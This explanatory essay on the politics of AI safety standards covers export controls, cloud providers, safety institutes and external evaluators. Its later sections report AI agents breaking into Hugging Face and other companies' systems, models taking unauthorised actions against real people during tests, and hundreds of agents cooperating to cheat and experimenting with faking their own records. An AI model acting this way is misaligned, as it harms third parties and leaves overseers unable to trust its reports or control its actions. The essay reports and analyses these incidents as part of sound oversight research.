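The US government uses the chip supply chain more forcefully than anyone else, by controlling exports. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules often. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, loosened the rules in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS would now decide case by case whether to license exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips; it had previously presumed it would refuse. The conditions capped each product's shipments to China and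 Macau at half of what US customers bought, and buyers had to screen out unauthorised remote users.

Chinese companies that couldn't buy chips under the controls could still rent them in other countries. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how firms such as Megaspeed filled data centres in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing time to Chinese technology companies. Chips were also smuggled into China. Epoch AI finds that trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia.

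A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets the rentals. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre, anywhere, that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is around 760 H100s. Training our 1.8 × 10²⁵ model on that many chips would take nearly two years.

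The limit covers linked data centres as well as single ones, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between two buildings. A Chinese developer could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. That would help it serve customers more than it would help it train a single large model, because training requires the chips to exchange results constantly.

The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes two exemptions. Exporters can ship to US-headquartered companies in those five countries without a licence if they file monthly reports, and the rule does not cover recommendation systems for online shops and social media. The rule also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled some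 model weights as well as chips.

None of this sets a safety standard. The November rule applies according to where a customer has its headquarters, regardless of how the customer tests its models. A careless developer headquartered in Canada can rent 10,000 chips from a US company's data centre in Malaysia, while a careful one headquartered in Shanghai can do so only if the supplier has a licence. The rule therefore affects who will be there to make the five choices, but not the choices themselves.

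The monthly reports show that the government can attach conditions to chips, and a licence could just as easily require an external evaluator's report on any model trained with them. That would give the government compulsory power over the judge and the consequence without a new law on AI safety. So far, American officials have used the controls for national security and trade, and they have disagreed even about those uses. BIS (2026) announced that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told The Wall Street Journal that this meant the Commerce Department had resisted "to the bitter end".

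Nvidia didn't get the rules it wanted either. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November, had lobbied President Trump for loose controls. The company designs most of the world's AI chips and could influence the rules on selling them. It may have helped bring about the January change, but it couldn't stop the November rule.

### Trusted partners

The United States also offers access to AI technology as a reward. It launched the *Pax Silica Declaration* in December 2025 with partners including Japan and South Korea. The signatories say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, from minerals and chips to frontier models. They also plan to protect sensitive technology together and reduce excessive dependence on unreliable suppliers.

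The declaration refers to trust throughout but contains no safety test for models. Partners earn trust through fair market practices and secure supply chains. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee access. Singapore took part in the launch, but eleven months later the November rule named it as a country with a high risk of diversion.

A group like this could later make access to chips depend on safety. Members might agree to sell only to developers that accept an outside test, and developers that refused would have few other places to buy. The current text commits members to partnership but doesn't specify who decides whether a partner still qualifies. In practice, the United States would probably decide, since it can withhold the most.

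### Could cloud providers enforce a standard?

Export controls work best before a chip leaves the country. Once a chip is in a data centre, the operator can still see who is using it. Richardson and colleagues take up an earlier proposal that operators could keep records for governments, check AI companies' claims about their compute use, and enforce rules.

A country that adopted the hypothetical pathogen rule could order every data-centre operator to report customers that use enough compute to train a frontier model. The operator would refuse to host the model until the customer provided the result of the pathogen trial. SB 1047, the bill California rejected, contained a much milder version of this.

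Governments can also use operators to exert power beyond their borders. A state can claim authority over its own companies abroad as well as over activity on its own territory. If Amazon runs a data centre in Germany and rents it to a Brazilian developer, Germany has a claim because the data centre is there, and the United States has one because Amazon is American. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports, so American orders to operators would affect many users abroad.

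But Richardson and colleagues point out that a legal claim doesn't guarantee control. Germany and the United States might give Amazon opposite orders. An operator can also see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but learns little from this about what the model can do. The operator may also have an interest in the result. Google would be enforcing the standard against Anthropic, a customer that competes with Google's own models. Google could benefit commercially from a strict reading of the trial's result.

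### Is compute the root of the rest?

Several writers treat compute as the power that underlies all the others. TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* argues that inequality in AI now lies in the capacity to produce it, and calls this structural power in Susan Strange's broad sense. *Programmable Sovereignty* contends that those who control compute can ignore rules that aren't backed by computing capacity, precisely when those rules matter most. Vili Lehdonvirta, who worked on the census of cloud providers, compares future producers of compute to oil states.

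If control of computing power decided safety standards, we'd expect the owners of compute to want similar rules and to get them. The cases so far don't fit this well. The big owners of data centres split over whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice. Europe wrote the Code despite having far less compute than the United States, and American companies changed their paperwork to follow it because they want to sell to Europeans. The EU's large market gives it power that doesn't depend on chips.

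*Programmable Sovereignty* is more persuasive about emergencies. If an American provider withdrew a model from Europe during a dispute, no clause in the Code would restore access. A European hospital that relied on the model would then pressure its own government to settle. A regulator that knows this may ask for less in the first place, leaving no record of the demands it held back. The paper proposes a modest amount of pooled public compute as a fallback.

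Dependence on cloud investors is a better candidate for structural power in Barnett and Duvall's sense, where a position gives its holder certain interests. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Yet Anthropic and Google disagreed about SB 1047, and OpenAI and Anthropic proposed quite different federal laws, although both rent computing power. This is evidence against the idea that AI developers take on the interests of the cloud companies they depend on.

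The relationship may still keep both sides from making some proposals. A lab that rents computing power from two of its investors is unlikely to campaign for a ban on cloud companies owning stakes in their customers. But both labs rent from several providers, which weakens any one provider's influence. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and even to Google.

Herrera proposes a framework for later research to test, in which infrastructure creates dependence that is hard to reverse but doesn't guarantee any particular outcome. This claim is more careful than most, and it fits the evidence on standards better than the comparison with oil does.

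### Models that anyone can download

The main limit on what control of chips can achieve is that a trained model can be copied. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their models, and businesses around the world, including American ones, build products on them. A company that could never afford to train such a model can run it on a few rented servers. The November rule may slow down a Chinese lab's next model, but it can't withdraw models that have already been published.

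Open weights also reduce the advantage of having a model to study. A university could run the pathogen trial on a downloaded model without asking its developer, publish the result and argue for a different threshold. It could also remove the model's safeguards to see what the model can do without them. People who want to misuse the model can remove them too, so a standard that relies on the developer to add safeguards after a bad result is less effective for open-weight models. The White House's August framework reportedly excludes open-weight models.

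Still, each new generation of models needs another training run, which again gives an advantage to those who own compute. If American companies pull further ahead because they have more chips, researchers who study downloadable models will be seeing the dangers of older systems. Serving millions of people also takes large data centres, even when the weights are free.

### Public compute

Governments have started to build alternatives. California's SB 53 set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The EU is planning "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Each would be small compared with OpenAI's 1.7 million H100 equivalents. But even with ordinary H100s, one gigafactory could finish our training run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations in under a week.

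A country can spend a lot on computing power and still depend on foreign firms. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that the "sovereign" products sold by Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and others often change the form of that dependence without ending it. A national data centre run by an American company with American chips gives the host country a building and a claim of jurisdiction, but the country still relies on American suppliers. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act tries to address this dependence by setting four tiers of sovereignty, with stricter requirements for European ownership in more sensitive work, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*.

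The Ada Lovelace Institute asks how far different kinds of public compute benefit the public. For safety standards, the answer depends on the terms on which the compute is provided. If a public body took over Google's data centres and kept renting them to the same developers at the same prices, Google DeepMind would become a tenant, but its safety framework would probably stay the same. If the public body refused to host any model without an outside test, that would change who judges a model's safety and what happens if it falls short, for every developer that needed the machines. Even then, the list of dangers might not change, because the public body would still have to ask somebody what to test for.

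Most of the tests in dispute don't need many chips. The pathogen trial takes 200 volunteers, some biologists to mark the answers and enough computing time for 100 people to use a chatbot. A public laboratory could easily pay for that, but it would also need the developer's permission to test a closed model.

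## How do experts settle what counts as a danger?

A public laboratory with its own chips and permission to test any model would still have to decide what to test for. It would probably ask people with a reputation in AI safety, and they would probably suggest pathogens and hacking before unfair loan decisions. Nobody would have to pressure them, because that is what most people in their field now mean by "safety".

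Productive power shapes standards through a shared vocabulary that marks some harms as safety problems and some people as experts on them before anyone votes on a draft or threatens a fine. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) argues that those who define harm and risk also set the limits of legitimate debate. The paper is about open-source models, but the point applies to safety standards too.

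Barnett and Duvall don't count free persuasion as power, so it matters how the vocabulary spread and whether it lasted when governments wanted something else.

### The word "frontier"

In 2021 AI safety was still a small field. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) described it as a "nascent research community" with no conference of its own. But the field had attracted interest from AI industry leaders and from philanthropists worried about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse.

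Two years later its concerns had reached heads of government. In May 2023 the chiefs of several leading labs signed a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. In November 28 countries and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain.

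*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, calls fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias "critically important". It also warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from "frontier" AI, a term that mainly covers general-purpose models at least as capable as the best at the time. The governments mostly welcomed work already under way elsewhere on bias and privacy, but for frontier risk they set themselves an agenda of research, evaluation metrics and testing tools.

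That agenda came with staff and money. Britain set up the first AI Safety Institute, commissioned a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and encouraged frontier companies to publish their safety policies, as a minister told the UK Parliament. An official who heard in 2024 that a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen had an obvious office to call. If a bank's model was refusing everyone from one neighbourhood, the official would have called a financial or equality regulator instead. The applicants weren't necessarily worse off, since those regulators enforce laws and the institute didn't. But as a result, people who knew about loan refusals had little part in writing the documents called safety standards.

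Researchers and companies popularized the word "frontier", but its definition has changed. California later defined a frontier model by training compute, while President Trump's order of June 2026 uses a classified test of a model's hacking skill. Under that order, the NSA decides which models count as frontier models. It tells developers "as appropriate" how it has classified a model, according to heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, so a company that didn't ask might not know that its own model was at the frontier.

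### The institutes drop "safety"

On 14 February 2025, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. In its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government promised a new team to work on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". But the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change".

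Kyle's two messages conflict less than they seem to. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the institute's work had never centred on bias. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained that his department dealt with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also kept one of the safety researchers' less conventional worries, that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was still "deeply concerned". The renaming made the institute's existing lack of focus on bias official, so staff who wanted to study bias would now be working against the institute's stated remit.

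The institute's new remit separates crimes from other wrongs, not future catastrophes from present harms. It includes fraud and images of child sexual abuse, which are both happening now. The institute may study a scammer's use of AI to empty a pensioner's bank account, but not an employer's AI that unfairly rejects the pensioner for a job.

The American institute followed on 3 June 2025, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". He told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Unfair hiring is much easier to demonstrate than a biological attack but isn't on the list, so the listed risks must have been chosen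 more for their relevance to national security than for how easily they can be demonstrated.

FedScoop described the centre's main role as "more or less the same", since it would still evaluate models and deal with industry. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. The statement supports both readings. The centre kept its testing role but also became responsible for protecting American companies from "burdensome" foreign regulation and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". These new responsibilities give it a reason to prefer standards that American companies already meet.

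By November 2026 the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. These changes probably matter more than the centre's names, because its tests won't shape anyone else's standards if nobody outside government can read them.

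### Can a president change the vocabulary?

The latest name reflects an order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026, telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the only consultation the order cites is a poll of Trump's social media followers. The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, so software such as a spam filter may count as super intelligence until the law changes. Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition.

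Some agencies moved quickly. NIST changed its main web page on AI the next day, and the page is now titled *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017). At NASA, top officials pushed staff to speed up changes to communications and digital systems, according to internal documents and recordings obtained by Dinner (2026, *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*). Other agencies were still using "AI" in December, even though Trump had called people who avoid the new term "the enemy" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

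This is compulsory power applied to words. It can change official names, but there is no sign that it has changed what anyone tests for. It might still make thinking less clear, because researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses people at nearly everything, and officials who want to warn about such a system now have to find another name for it.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

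The biggest change in wording came at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit's declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) has the support of 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. It contains none of the words "safety", "risk", "harm", "rights", "bias" or "frontier". Its subjects are access to AI, economic growth, science, skills and energy. One short passage recognises the importance of "security in AI systems" and "industry-led voluntary measures".

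Both the campaigners against discrimination and the people worried about catastrophe lost. If the campaigners had displaced the other group, "rights" and "bias" would have replaced "frontier". The change partly reflects who took part, since many of the new signatories have no frontier developer and want affordable access to other countries' models. A text that had to suit the United States, China, Russia and Iran was also likely to have little substance.

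The United States pushed in the same direction. MeriTalk reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, praised Vice President JD Vance's attempt at the 2025 Paris summit to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". The United States had refused to sign the Paris declaration, but it signed this one. Britain's renaming came days after the Paris summit, and Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle sounded much like the Americans.

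The New Delhi summit changed little in practice for frontier developers. Its signatories mostly "take note" of voluntary platforms and guidelines. California's SB 53, which is written in terms of catastrophic risks and frontier frameworks, stayed in force, and Illinois adopted a similar law five months after the summit. Diplomats can drop a term without changing anyone's legal duties once legislators have written it into a statute.

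### Who are the experts?

To study the people who supplied the original vocabulary, Ahmed and colleagues observed online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises their findings that these people form close-knit networks, share jargon, rely heavily on trust and reputation, and have an outsized influence on policy for such a small group. Many members have roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and in longtermism, which gives great weight to future generations. An ethnography like this can show how a newcomer learns which questions the group respects, but it can't measure how much the group changed any particular law.

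In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. "Safety" included control, robustness and existential risk, while "ethics" covered fairness, accountability and the present effects of AI on society. The two fields were almost equal in size, with 45% of the papers matching only safety keywords and 46% only ethics keywords.

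They then mapped who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with a single paper. By their measure, 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. But 51% of these authors had a mixed record, so the figure probably depends a lot on how the calculation treats them. To see what chance alone would produce, Roytburg and Miller also shuffled the field labels among the same authors:

| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
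|---|---|---|
| Safety and ethics authors connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest links between the fields that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| The same for the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |

The first row shows a real gap, since fewer pairs are connected than expected by chance. The other two rows are less striking. The shuffled network depends on a few go-betweens almost as much as the fields do, although Roytburg and Miller stress the fields' dependence on them.

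Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship instead of citations, which they consider a noisy sign of influence, so researchers in the two fields may read each other's work more than they collaborate. They also excluded preprints and companies' technical reports, where labs publish much of their safety work. Even if the two fields publish equal numbers of papers, they may not have equal influence on governments.

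The money is harder to trace. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critique of the field, cites Ahmed and colleagues on the field's "overlapping funding networks". Governments now also pay for some of the work: the American centre gets $10 million a year and its British counterpart about eight times as much. A funder can affect a standard without dictating results. If it pays for ten people to learn how to test models for biological danger, those ten will be available when a government wants to hire an expert, and will know how to run that test.

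The Carnegie report on SB 53 offers a small example of how people move between organizations. Singer and colleagues list 18 writers and advisers and note that six have changed jobs. Three went to Anthropic, OpenAI and California's emergency office. Two joined Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. One joined the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had objected to the renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute.

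One report can't represent a field, and the last move shows that the group includes critics. It's also proper for a state to hire people who understand its law. But suppose a researcher at a lab learns to measure how much a model helps amateurs make pathogens, then advises a state on what to ask developers, and finally joins the office that reads the answers. At each stage, the pathogen test will seem the natural place to start. Someone who had spent ten years helping people appeal wrongful benefit refusals would start elsewhere, and none of the affiliations listed in the report suggests that kind of work.

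### Catastrophe or everyday harm?

People can argue for putting catastrophes first and still think discrimination is important. Societies made cars and railways safer by studying accidents, but they couldn't learn much from a disaster that killed most of the people who would study it. Discrimination was also illegal in many places before AI existed, whereas no agency was responsible for checking whether a chatbot could help start a pandemic.

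Even a small chance of a catastrophe can outweigh a common harm. If a model creates a 1% chance of a pandemic that would kill 10 million people, the expected loss is 100,000 deaths, which few everyday harms from AI could match. The evidence of danger has also become stronger. Singer and colleagues write that once hypothetical risks are now "serious, documented concerns", because models have exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases.

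Critics can answer that the 1% estimate is uncertain, while the harm to a family that has already lost its benefits is not. If the true figure is 0.1%, the expected loss falls to 10,000, and there is no record of past AI pandemics to show which figure is right. The estimates also come largely from people whose field matters more if the number is high.

*Whose Safety?* argues that this way of counting catastrophic harm has shaped the companies' safety frameworks, and that the field doesn't consider anti-Blackness or discrimination catastrophic enough to address. A standard can exclude such harms without anyone intending it, because of how it counts harm. For example, a rule that covers only single incidents injuring at least 50 people would never apply to a hiring tool that wrongly rejects 50,000 applicants one at a time.

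The paper also draws on work by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that traces the field's ideas back to eugenics. This is a much weaker argument about standards, because whether a test for pathogens works and protects people doesn't depend on what its inventors believed.

Roytburg and Miller describe two further arguments about priorities. Critics of the safety field say that work on speculative dangers takes talent, money and attention away from people suffering now. Critics of the ethics field say that demands for justice are too vague to build into a model. The vagueness complaint seems overstated, because American employers have had official guidelines for measuring unequal hiring rates since 1978. The distraction complaint is hard to test because nobody knows where the money would otherwise have gone. Britain's institute did exclude bias from its work, but the department above it kept funding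 work on the subject.

Some researchers think the quarrel is exaggerated. Roytburg and Miller point out that one side works on transparency and the other on interpretability (finding out how a model reaches its answers), and that both deal with systems nobody can see into. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) draws on research into the safety of aircraft and medicines, where engineers study ordinary failures as well as disasters. An outside evaluator with good access to a model could test it for both bias and biological danger.

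They are probably right about the research. The conflict is sharper in institutions, which have to choose which dangers to address. An institute with money for ten tests can't run twenty, and a legislator negotiating a short bill will drop some dangers from it to keep others in.

### Safety engineers and lawyers

Another split, between the safety engineers and the lawyers who write rules for AI, makes standards hard to write even when everybody agrees on the danger. According to Just Security, safety engineers ask how a system fails, how to test it and how to measure the risk before release. Lawyers ask who is responsible, what procedure people are owed before a decision affects them, and how they can challenge it afterwards. Few people are skilled in both kinds of work.

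Under the invented pathogen rule, an engineer reports that a model raised amateurs' success rate by eight points, with a wide margin of error. A lawyer wants to know whether a careful developer would have released the model. The engineer's result doesn't settle that question, and the engineer can't use the word "careful" to work out how many volunteers to recruit.

Real laws have the same problem. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be accurate and secure, and that people be able to oversee them. The most accurate design may be one that people can't oversee effectively, and the Act leaves that conflict to be resolved in standards. President Biden's 2023 order had the opposite problem. It went into detail about testing for dangerous capabilities, which is an engineer's concern, but didn't explain how a bad result would affect a company's liability for harm.

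Just Security recommends that engineers and lawyers draft each provision together, because a group that only reviews a finished text tends to adopt its vocabulary. Joint drafting would help, but it wouldn't give either group a reason to make the rules strict. When the two sides can't produce a usable definition, companies supply their own, as they are doing in Europe. The 1978 hiring guidelines show that a shared language is possible, because they turned the legal idea of unjustified disparity into pass rates that an employer could calculate.

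### Did the words come first?

If expert framing shaped the standards, experts should have named the dangers before anything went wrong. Hacking fits this pattern. The governments at Bletchley said in 2023 that they were especially concerned about cybersecurity, nearly three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Trump's order to build a hacking benchmark came a month before the break-in, so the break-in can't explain the order. The models' growing skill at hacking can explain much of it, and in that case the experts were partly just right about the danger.

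Government priorities explain the renamings better than events do, since no accident prompted either one. Politicians removed "safety" from both names and excluded bias from both remits, but the tests for cyber, chemical and biological dangers remained. These were the dangers on the experts' list that security officials had worried about long before chatbots existed.

Accidents can change a standard, but some have more effect than others. The Dutch benefits scandal harmed thousands of families, yet no frontier standard now tests for wrongful accusations of fraud. The 2026 break-ins led to a White House accord within weeks. Officials had already learned to think of hacking by a frontier model as a safety problem, whereas they treated the Dutch case as discrimination or bad administration. Other possible reasons are that the Dutch algorithm wasn't a frontier model and that technology companies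 can get a president's attention more easily than families on benefits can.

A model acting against its developer's wishes is the hardest test for expert framing, because researchers stressed this danger and security officials didn't traditionally worry about it. The Bletchley text mentions "unintended issues of control". Two years later, Lutnick's statement discussed "covert, malicious behavior" only as a possible feature of adversaries' systems. Then American models began breaking into other companies' networks. The September 2026 accord covers models that hack "in unintended ways", and in October Senators Cantwell and Rounds called for mandatory standards and for tests of whether models can escape from isolated environments (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

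Researchers had proposed the idea years earlier, and it helped officials see the break-ins as more than ordinary computer crime. But it had been easy to ignore in Washington while no security agency supported it and no accident had illustrated it.

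## Who tests AI models, and on whose terms?

Researchers can put a danger on the official list, as they did with models that act against their developers' wishes, but a danger rarely gets a threshold until someone can measure it. For example, China's 2024 guidance mentioned models that deceive people, but the national standard that followed has no pass mark for deception. President Trump's June order sets a threshold only for hacking, which testers already knew how to score.

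### How a test score becomes a condition of release

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, for example, its safety framework required stronger safeguards for any model that could substantially help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The model's system card (the developer's published report on its tests) describes a trial much like the invented pathogen rule. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed.

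The internet group scored 25% on average and the Claude group 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had calculated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that five or more would add significant risk. The model passed by that measure, but Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

That was sensible, given how little the trial could prove. Each average had a margin of error of 13 points. At the extremes of both margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50/38) or as high as 6.3 (76/12). Anthropic's own staff debated the issues the test raised and settled them.

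Tests from outside a company have a less direct effect. OpenAI uses some of them to supplement the tests in its Preparedness Framework. One is the non-profit evaluator METR's "time horizon", which measures how long a task can take a human before a model usually fails at it. Another is the Virology Capabilities Test. Its makers reported in 2025 that expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. No law specifies what a developer must do after such a result.

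### Who controls the benchmarks?

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that control of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) brings "epistemic power over the narrative of AI progress". This is productive power, because a benchmark score settles what people take to be known about a model. The argument starts from a simple model of a score:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here s is the published score, q is the model's real ability, and ξ is systematic error, which can arise if the model saw the questions during training. ε is random noise, and B is the benchmark's validity, meaning how well its questions tell the best models apart. If validity halves, the typical random error doubles, for example from two points to four. A real gap of three points between two models, already hard to see, would then be smaller than the noise.

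Benchmarks become less valid as models improve, because a question that every leading model can answer no longer separates them. Only experts can write harder questions, and those experts are scarce and expensive. A private company that pays them bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so it invests too little. Esposito and Zhang therefore want benchmarks to be publicly funded and independently managed, with secret questions but public procedures. Trump's order keeps the threshold for its hacking benchmark secret as well.

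This argument fits rankings better than safety standards. A biology test that every model fails can't rank them, but it would reassure a health ministry. When every model passes, the developer can no longer use the test to show that its model is safe, so it needs more expensive evidence, such as a trial with volunteers. Fewer outsiders can afford to repeat such a trial, so the developer's result is harder to challenge.

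### Who lets the evaluators in?

External evaluators, which include government institutes, non-profits and commercial firms, all depend on developers for access to unreleased models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given early versions of o3 to the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, a commercial tester now called Irregular. OpenAI said it includes such testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant.

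| Evaluator | Who grants access | Who pays | What it can publish | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The developer | The UK government | Its findings; it has named models that misbehaved | No |
| CAISI (US) | The developer | The US government | It had stopped publishing research by November 2026 | No |
| METR | The developer | Mostly donors; OpenAI gave free use of its models for the Hugging Face investigation | Its own report, after OpenAI removed non-public information | No |
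| Apollo Research, in its OpenAI pilot | OpenAI | OpenAI supplies the compute | Two reports, with limits on confidential information and employees' statements | No |
| Commercial testers, such as Irregular | The client | Usually the client | Whatever the contract allows | No |

Public funding seems to help evaluators speak freely. The UK institute announced that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The announcement embarrassed the institute as well as the companies, because the institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safety filters.

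Evaluators can cause harm themselves. Irregular mistakenly gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 internet access when setting up a test, and during the test the model broke into another company's systems.

### METR investigates OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter urging the Trump administration to investigate with the help of independent auditors (ARI, 2026). OpenAI had already arranged an investigation by a group it chose itself, the AI safety organisation METR. The two agreed terms on 29 July, and METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

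METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence. The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide what they did. It excluded questions about whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how extensive the damage was, and how good the company's own investigation and planned repairs were.

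Those exclusions matter for a safety standard. A plane crash investigation that covered the pilot's decisions but not the airline's maintenance would give regulators little idea of what to require. METR had itself argued that a full investigation should look for causes in a model's training and assess whether the planned fixes would address them, according to The Decoder. It accepted that this could take weeks or months.

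METR had extensive but limited access at OpenAI. The visit was supposed to last two days, but after METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice, for six days in all. The number of transcripts grew from about 285 to around 1,300, with the agents' reasoning intact. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search the company's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

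OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than a hundred. METR kept the right to tell readers if OpenAI had cut something important, and stated that OpenAI had not done so except where the report noted it.

METR's report, published on 26 August, was unflattering to OpenAI. It described hundreds of agents working together to cheat, and agents experimenting with faking their own records. But METR admitted in a footnote that it had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. It said these worries "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions.

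That admission is good evidence of structural power. METR's work depends on companies giving it access, so it has an interest in not making them regret doing so, even without anyone threatening it. Refusing a fee doesn't remove that interest.

OpenAI also used the report to answer its critics. When Representative Greg Casar asked for the incident logs, the company didn't release them and pointed to METR's work, among other material. Casar called the response "insufficient" in a reply that his office published.

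### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team about five weeks after METR's report came out. They were Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact at the company; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

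The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that the reason for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of entering an executive's email account. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni blamed the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking to the press and said they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending METR's work or limiting what auditors could see.

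Nobody outside the company can tell who is right. A developer has secrets worth protecting, and an employer may have good reasons not to publish evidence about former staff. But an evaluator relies on employees to explain records and mention ones it didn't know about. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, an engineer who has watched METR's main contact leave with a security guard, and doesn't know what he did wrong, may decide to answer only the questions asked.

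One of the letter's fears proved wrong when OpenAI announced plans in November for two more assessments by METR. There is more evidence for the fear of limited access.

### What happened to "employee-like access"?

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle gave OpenAI time to fix problems before an assessor published them. Such a delay is reasonable for a security hole. By publishing its terms first, OpenAI also set the agenda for its own examination, which is a form of institutional power.

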